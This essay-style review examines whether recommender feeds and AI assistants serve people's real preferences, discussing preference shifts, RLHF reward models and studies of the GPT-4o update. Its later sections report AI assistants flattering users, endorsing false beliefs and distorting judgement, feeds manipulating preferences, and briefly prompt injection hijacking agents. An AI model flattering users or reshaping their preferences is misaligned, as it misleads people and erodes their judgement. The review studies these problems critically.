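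*Recognising the importance of preference change* takes the objection further. Favouring conditions such as full information, calm and plenty of time is itself a preference about how to form preferences, and not everybody shares it. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. A platform that trusts only the preferences Ruth has when she is calm is favouring conditions that she might not choose herself.

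One reply is that no platform can avoid taking sides. Stray and colleagues argue that there is no value-neutral method of ethics, and that even when people vote, somebody has to choose what they vote on. A platform that ranks by engagement has chosen to follow Ruth's behaviour at midnight. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks behavioural data is neutral, but it does not show that the platform should follow her morning preferences instead.

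The charge of paternalism also applies to some of the conditions more than others. Giving Ruth information or better options leaves the choice with her, but making up for weak self-control may mean withholding something she wants at that moment. The charge is much weaker if she sets the limit herself. However, a limit she can lift at midnight may not restrain her much, so an effective limit has to hold even when she later wants to lift it.

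### The claims of the impulsive self

It is not obvious that reflective preferences should always take priority. The libertarian in the dialogue says that people sometimes just want to indulge, and that nobody should make them feel bad about it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* argues more carefully that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. If Ruth loved the clips and only faintly wished she were the sort of person who read poetry, a feed full of poetry would serve her badly.

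Second-order preferences can also be misguided. Teaching notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College include the question of whether somebody might be freer acting on a desire they wish they didn't have. A man raised to despise his attraction to other men is a plausible case. Another question in the notes is why anyone should stop at the second order, since people can have preferences about their second-order preferences too. According to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt turned in his later articles to the question of which of these higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. That may be the right question, but it is hard to see how a platform could measure wholeheartedness.

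Reflective preferences work better in these cases than second-order ones. A person with plenty of self-control can still choose an evening of rubbish, and shame based on false beliefs may fade with better information. But if Ruth knows all the facts, could stop, and is still torn, the three conditions don't determine which of her conflicting preferences should prevail.

### Feeds and self-knowledge

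Brown approaches the conflict through authenticity, or being true to oneself. He thinks this requires, at a minimum, acting on desires one endorses and understanding what those desires are. He argues that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires by design, because clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of them. But feeds can also help people understand themselves.

Brown's real example is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle has objected that people who rely on algorithms to learn what they think or want give up the job of deciding for themselves. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question that House answered herself, rather than simply deferring to them.

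A feed can also mislead users. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she has been behaving like a conservative, and begins to avoid her relatives. But the system may have picked the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a London neighbourhood with a large Muslim population. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain which similarities between users led to a recommendation.

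Brown also wants platforms to give users more control, but he sees a tension between control and discovery, because House would probably never have asked for the playlist. He proposes that platforms tell users what group their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of that content. This would preserve some chance of discovery if people read the explanations and the explanations are accurate. Brown acknowledges that nobody yet has the technical means to explain the most sophisticated systems.

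House's case complicates the argument for serving reflective preferences. The argument assumes that a platform could in principle find out what these preferences are and then serve them, but some of House's formed in response to what she saw.

### When the feed changes what people want

A preference shift occurs when what a system shows a person changes what they want. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) studied the process theoretically in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. In one of their scenarios, a system responds to a user's behaviour until it shows mainly objectionable videos, which the user may come to seek out and like.

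Suppose Ruth had no taste for shouting until her feed gave her one. The feed has got worse by her earlier preferences but is excellent by her later ones. If only the later preferences count, a platform can succeed by changing people until they like whatever it offers. But counting only the earlier ones would mean that a feed should never help anyone acquire a new taste, such as a taste for opera.

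In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that platforms forecast how a new ranking would shift users' preferences before launching it. Their model, trained on records of what users saw and chose, estimates each user's current preferences and how these change. To simulate the new ranking, it repeatedly predicts a user's choice, adds that choice to the user's history and updates its estimate of the user's preferences.

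To judge the forecast, they compare it with two kinds of preference that they consider relatively safe: those the user started with, and the "natural" ones the user would develop if the system picked items at random. They then train the ranking to maximise a sum:

Score = engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under natural preferences

Each term can have its own weight, but they weight all three equally in their experiments. Suppose months of outrage clips would lead Ruth to value a clip at 5, though she would have valued it at 1 initially and at 2 after a random feed. The clip scores 8. If a feed of calm reports would lead her to value a report at 4, and she would have valued it at 4 initially and at 3 after a random feed, the report scores 11. The sum therefore ranks the report above the clip, although ranking by current preferences alone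 would favour the clip.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives average total engagement over a simulated history, measured by each kind of preference.

| Ranking | Current | Initial | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the long-term sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

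The ranking that maximised long-term engagement drove users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by their initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. Maximising the sum largely prevented this, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than with the long-term ranking and 8 per cent lower than with the short-term one, a reduction Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

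A real platform cannot see users' true preferences, so it would have to rely on the trained model. When Carroll and colleagues relied on the model too, the penalised ranking still scored far higher, totalling 15.52 across the three measures against 3.36 for the harmful ranking. But the model estimated the harmful ranking's total at 7.17, so a platform would have underestimated the damage.

The simulation is designed to reward changing users' preferences, so it is evidence that the method can detect manipulation, but not evidence of how often real feeds manipulate people. The method also infers preferences from choices and treats engagement as value to the user. If Ruth already watched the clips compulsively on her first day, the method would record them as her initial preference and protect that preference.

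Ashton and Franklin call the idea of penalising the wrong shifts promising, but object that a random feed is a poor standard for identifying them, since people welcome some changes that a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would benefit from a system that helped him acquire the taste, but Carroll and colleagues' method might penalise it. Ashton and Franklin conclude that only second-order preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. People also care how a change comes about, so somebody who wants to like mushrooms may still object to a hidden campaign to make him like them.

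They suggest that a system that could predict a shift in a user's preferences should ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. This would need forecasts like those Carroll and colleagues produce, so the two proposals fit together fairly well. But a system could also change people's second-order preferences and then obtain consent honestly. After a year of clips, for example, Ruth might be proud of her anger. Ashton and Franklin think second-order preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, though an event such as a chronic illness can change them, and they leave open how easily a recommender could.

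### A justification without a theory

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) say that most recommender research does not address these problems. They describe the field's dominant view as being that recommender systems estimate users' preferences and use the estimates to recommend items that are good for users. They point out that this is a moral justification, because it defends the systems by their effect on welfare, measured by how far people's preferences are satisfied.

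The justification works only if choices are good evidence of preferences and satisfying those preferences makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that most of its research therefore lacks an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. Instead, this research refers vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. They doubt that recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter, and call for an interdisciplinary research programme to develop the missing account and theory.

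Ruth's case shows how the justification can fail. If "preference" means whatever disposes her to watch, the platform has excellent data on her preferences but no reason to think that satisfying them is good for her. If it means something that would improve her life, satisfying it is worthwhile, but an hour of viewing doesn't measure it. Researchers who measure the first and then claim to serve users have switched to the second meaning. Self-fulfilling predictions, which Khosrowi and Beck list among their paper's subjects, make this mistake harder to notice, because a feed that has led Ruth to like the clips will predict her viewing very accurately.

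This directly supports the essay's thesis, because the essay also rejects inferring preference from choice and welfare from preference. Recognizing that these inferences are unreliable doesn't require a full theory of welfare.

The critique applies more strongly to attempts to repair the practice. Anyone who concludes from the essay that platforms need better evidence of preferences still has to explain which preferences matter for welfare, and why. Reflective preferences are a natural candidate, but someone still has to explain why preferences formed with information, options and self-control are better for the person who has them.

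*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that philosophers and welfare economists are justified in relying on theories that count only informed preferences, though it accepts that such theories face significant conceptual and practical challenges. If that is right, recommender researchers could answer the charge of incoherence by adopting such a theory. They would then need evidence of what people want when informed, and a log of Ruth's evenings contains very little.

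## Preferences as a target for AI assistants and language-model recommenders

AI assistants such as ChatGPT raise the same problem as feeds, because companies train many of them partly on which answers people pick or rate highly. Someone who clicks the thumbs-up on an answer is stating a preference about one item, seconds after seeing it. An assistant trained on such clicks learns to write answers that please people immediately.

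### From ratings to behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a language model that can already write passable answers and has it write several for the same prompt. People compare these answers in pairs and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. Under the most common assumption, the scores should satisfy:

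P(people pick A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores imply an even split, and a wider gap implies a more uneven one. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training on human feedback affects sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. In the idealised case, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

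As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. The original model's answers agree with the user 20 per cent of the time and correct the mistake the rest of the time. When people compare the two answers, 60 per cent pick the one that agrees with the user, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher.

| Optimisation strength β | Chance that the assistant agrees |
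|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training turns a modest bias in the ratings into a strong tendency in the assistant. If 60 per cent of raters had picked the correction instead, training at β = 5 would have cut the chance of agreement to 3 per cent.

To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement,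 and less often on the others.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the Sydney example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they didn't test it on a real assistant. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their beliefs.

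They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour answers that match it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

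OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. As in a feed's value model, the choice of weights matters. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

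OpenAI does not blame the ratings alone, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. It still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The case shows that ratings can do damage when they gain weight relative to other signals, but it doesn't show how much of the damage here came from them.

Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI normally judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, which reflect both stated and revealed preferences. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

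In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if users eventually tire of flattery or notice that it harms them, but less if flattery changes their judgement, because they might then remain satisfied.

### Flattery and user feedback

The strongest evidence that flattery does affect judgement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026). Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or other harms. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility and repair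 a conflict.

In one of these experiments, reported in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic assistant and others a more candid one. Those who got the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on ratings or expected return visits would have chosen the sycophantic version.

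The experiment measured participants' intentions, not whether they apologised. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. But people in the candid group had similar conflicts, and random assignment is unlikely to have put the blameless ones in the other group. The assistant changed what people thought of their own conduct, and they liked it more for doing so.

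Data from real use shows a similar pattern, with one exception. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which an assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when the assistant had actually distorted value judgements or actions, but still above average when it had distorted beliefs. This may be because people can come to regret a message they sent or a decision they made, but don't know anything is wrong when they have accepted a false belief. If so, waiting for later feedback would catch only some of the harm.

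### A recommender with a readable profile

Language models may also offer feeds a way out of their reliance on clicks, because people can tell them what they want in ordinary words. In the July 2025 revision of their paper, Lazar and colleagues propose recommenders built on this ability. The model would learn a user's goals, write them down and rank items against them, with the aim of serving reflective preferences. The proposal also targets mass surveillance, the concentration of power in a few platforms, and users' weak control over their own attention. It has four parts:

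- a profile of the user's preferences and relevant social values, which the user can read and correct
- a record of the user's earlier feed, including how varied it was and which themes kept coming up
- a source of candidate items, either from a platform or from an agent that browses the web
- a reasoning engine that uses the other three to rank the candidates

Ruth's profile might say that she wants to follow local politics, prefers reporting to argument, and likes watching shouting matches on Fridays. On a Tuesday, the engine could put a report above a clip she would be more likely to watch. If she asked why, the engine could show her the relevant line of the profile, and she could edit that line. Lazar and colleagues concede that a model's explanation does not yet perfectly match how it reached its answer.

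Lazar and colleagues also list obstacles, starting with cost. Language models are less efficient than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades, though they expect falling prices to make the costs similar within the life of a new platform. *CLEAR* (2026) proposes a smaller change, adding an editable profile to an existing recommender. The profile influences which items the system retrieves and how it ranks them, while the platform keeps its ranking models.

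The burden on users is harder to deal with. Most people ignore the controls they already have, and Lazar and colleagues admit there is "no easy solution" beyond careful design. The interviews that Popowski and colleagues tested can improve a feed, but only for people willing to complete them.

Another obstacle is that language models have not yet been shown to keep a stable picture of a person's preferences over time. In reply, Lazar and colleagues cite work by Ramos and others (2024), in which written profiles performed about as well as a standard statistical method. They also suggest structured profiles, in which some preferences are nearly absolute and others much softer. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies find written profiles as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate. It adds that they may be especially useful for new users, because the system has little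 of their behaviour to learn from.

This evidence is encouraging about accuracy but reveals little about whether profiles capture reflective preferences. According to *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), Ramos and others claim that profiles can match the predictive performance of users' raw review histories. But a profile of what Ruth wants on reflection should predict her late-night viewing rather badly. A profile that users recognise doesn't guarantee good recommendations either. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak correlation between how well a profile seemed to represent a person and how well the recommendations performed.

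Manipulation is a further risk. Web pages can contain hidden instructions that hijack a language model, an attack called prompt injection, and a hijacked agent would have a detailed description of its user. Lazar and colleagues call the threat serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo", and point to security research already under way. Their comparison needs more argument, because an agent that can act for its user can do more damage than a feed that only orders posts. They also do not discuss the less dramatic risk of flattery. A model trained on people's approval might write Ruth a flattering profile, which she would be unlikely to correct.

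Lazar and colleagues expect existing platforms to adopt only the parts of the idea that leave their surveillance and power intact, and to lobby against independent agents. But they argue that regulators have the authority to protect competition, and that agents may take over much of computing anyway. They accept that this could give technology companies finer control over people's lives. The idea has an advantage over asking platforms to change their weights, because it does not depend on their goodwill.

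They are also not very worried about filter bubbles because, they argue, people can already confine themselves to agreeable sources and mostly don't. The Twitter audit gives some reason for doubt, since ranking by stated preferences removed many political opponents from users' feeds. Users could request diversity in their profiles, but only if they want it.

### Standards in place of preferences

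These repairs all try to find out more accurately what people prefer. But in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. They identify four theses behind what they call the preferentist approach. "Expected utility" here means the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

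| Thesis | Main objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible | People make systematic errors, and their preferences derive from values and reasons | Model how people weigh their values with limited time and thought |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI should be judged by that standard | Rationality does not require a complete ranking of outcomes, and the theory does not settle which preferences are acceptable | Build limited tools, or systems that can reason about norms |
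| An AI system serves one person by maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and conflict between situations | Hold an assistant to the ideal of a good assistant |
| An AI system serves many people by maximising their combined preferences | People's preferences may not be comparable, and no developer has the incentive to serve everybody impartially | Hold each system to norms that the people affected negotiate |

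The objection to the first thesis also applies to RLHF. The formula for fitting a reward model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick what is better for them and otherwise err at random. But a liking for flattery, like weak self-control when using a feed, leads to systematic errors, so the reward model treats that liking as part of what people value.

The theory is also poorly suited to hard choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe somebody who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A single score for each option cannot represent this, and an assistant that maximises such a score will push the person towards one option.

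In their view, a good assistant would help the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, and would sometimes put the user's values ahead of an immediate request. It would also respect other people, for instance by refusing to help an angry user harm someone. It would still have to learn each user's preferences, but would treat them as information about how to help.

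Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters already apply a standard when they judge whether an answer is truthful or follows instructions, even though developers call the result a preference. A user's thumbs-up may not reflect any such standard. This helps explain the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy but users' ratings rewarded it.

The obvious worry is who sets the standards. When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its standards fairly. Where that is impractical, they want the system to follow norms those people would hypothetically agree to. This raises much of the same difficulty as reflective preferences, since somebody has to decide what people would accept under suitable conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people will agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every outcome.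 That is plausible for a rule against endorsing false claims, but less plausible for a rule about how bluntly an assistant should speak to somebody who has asked for comfort.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the essay by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani once, in a passage on recommender systems that treat the items people engage with as the ones they find most rewarding. They also thank Stray, among many others, for conversations that informed their ideas. They reject the same two inferences as the essay but go further, arguing that even a perfect record of someone's preferences would not settle how an assistant should treat that person.

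### Preferences that form through interaction

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite *Beyond Preferences* and share its doubts about fixed preferences, but focus mainly on how AI systems change what people want. They hold that preferences are layered, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Preferences also change over time, and people partly construct them through interaction, including with whoever is trying to measure them. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. Their answers therefore did not simply reflect preferences they already had.

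Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences and beliefs as things that change in response to the system's actions and the design of its interface. The system should try to improve the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- It should not increase conflict between the layers of the person's preferences.
- The person should endorse the outcome when looking back.
- It should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast.
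- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

A developer would apply the limit on influence by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, and adding up the gaps over time. Suppose Ruth's taste for shouting, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 2 under the baseline but rise to 3, 5 and 6 over three months with a new feed. The gaps of 1, 3 and 4 add up to 8, so a total limit of 6 would rule out the feed. Kanwal and Tran add a cap on the gap at each moment, which they describe as a limit on speed. As written, though, the cap limits distance from the baseline, so a cap of 4 would allow a jump from 2 to 6 in one day but forbid a rise from 2 to 7 over ten years.

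The constraints work better together. A feed that made Ruth proud of her anger could pass the test of looking back, because she would be judging it by her new preferences, but it might violate the limit on influence. Sycophancy is a harder case. The rule about beliefs covers factual errors but not moral disagreement, so it might not apply to an assistant that convinces a user they were right in a quarrel.

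Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. For an educational system, for example, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline, which would allow more influence than a baseline of doing nothing. They acknowledge that such choices are partly moral, and that someone with an addiction may need more intervention than a strict limit would permit.

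Their account gives another reason to accept the essay's claim that choices do not reveal what people want, since people sometimes have no settled preference until they choose. This reason is more convincing for weak preferences, because the research Kanwal and Tran cite finds that choosing changes preferences most often when they were already weak or uncertain. That describes a user with no firm view about which video to watch next much better than one who has wanted for years to spend less time on their phone.
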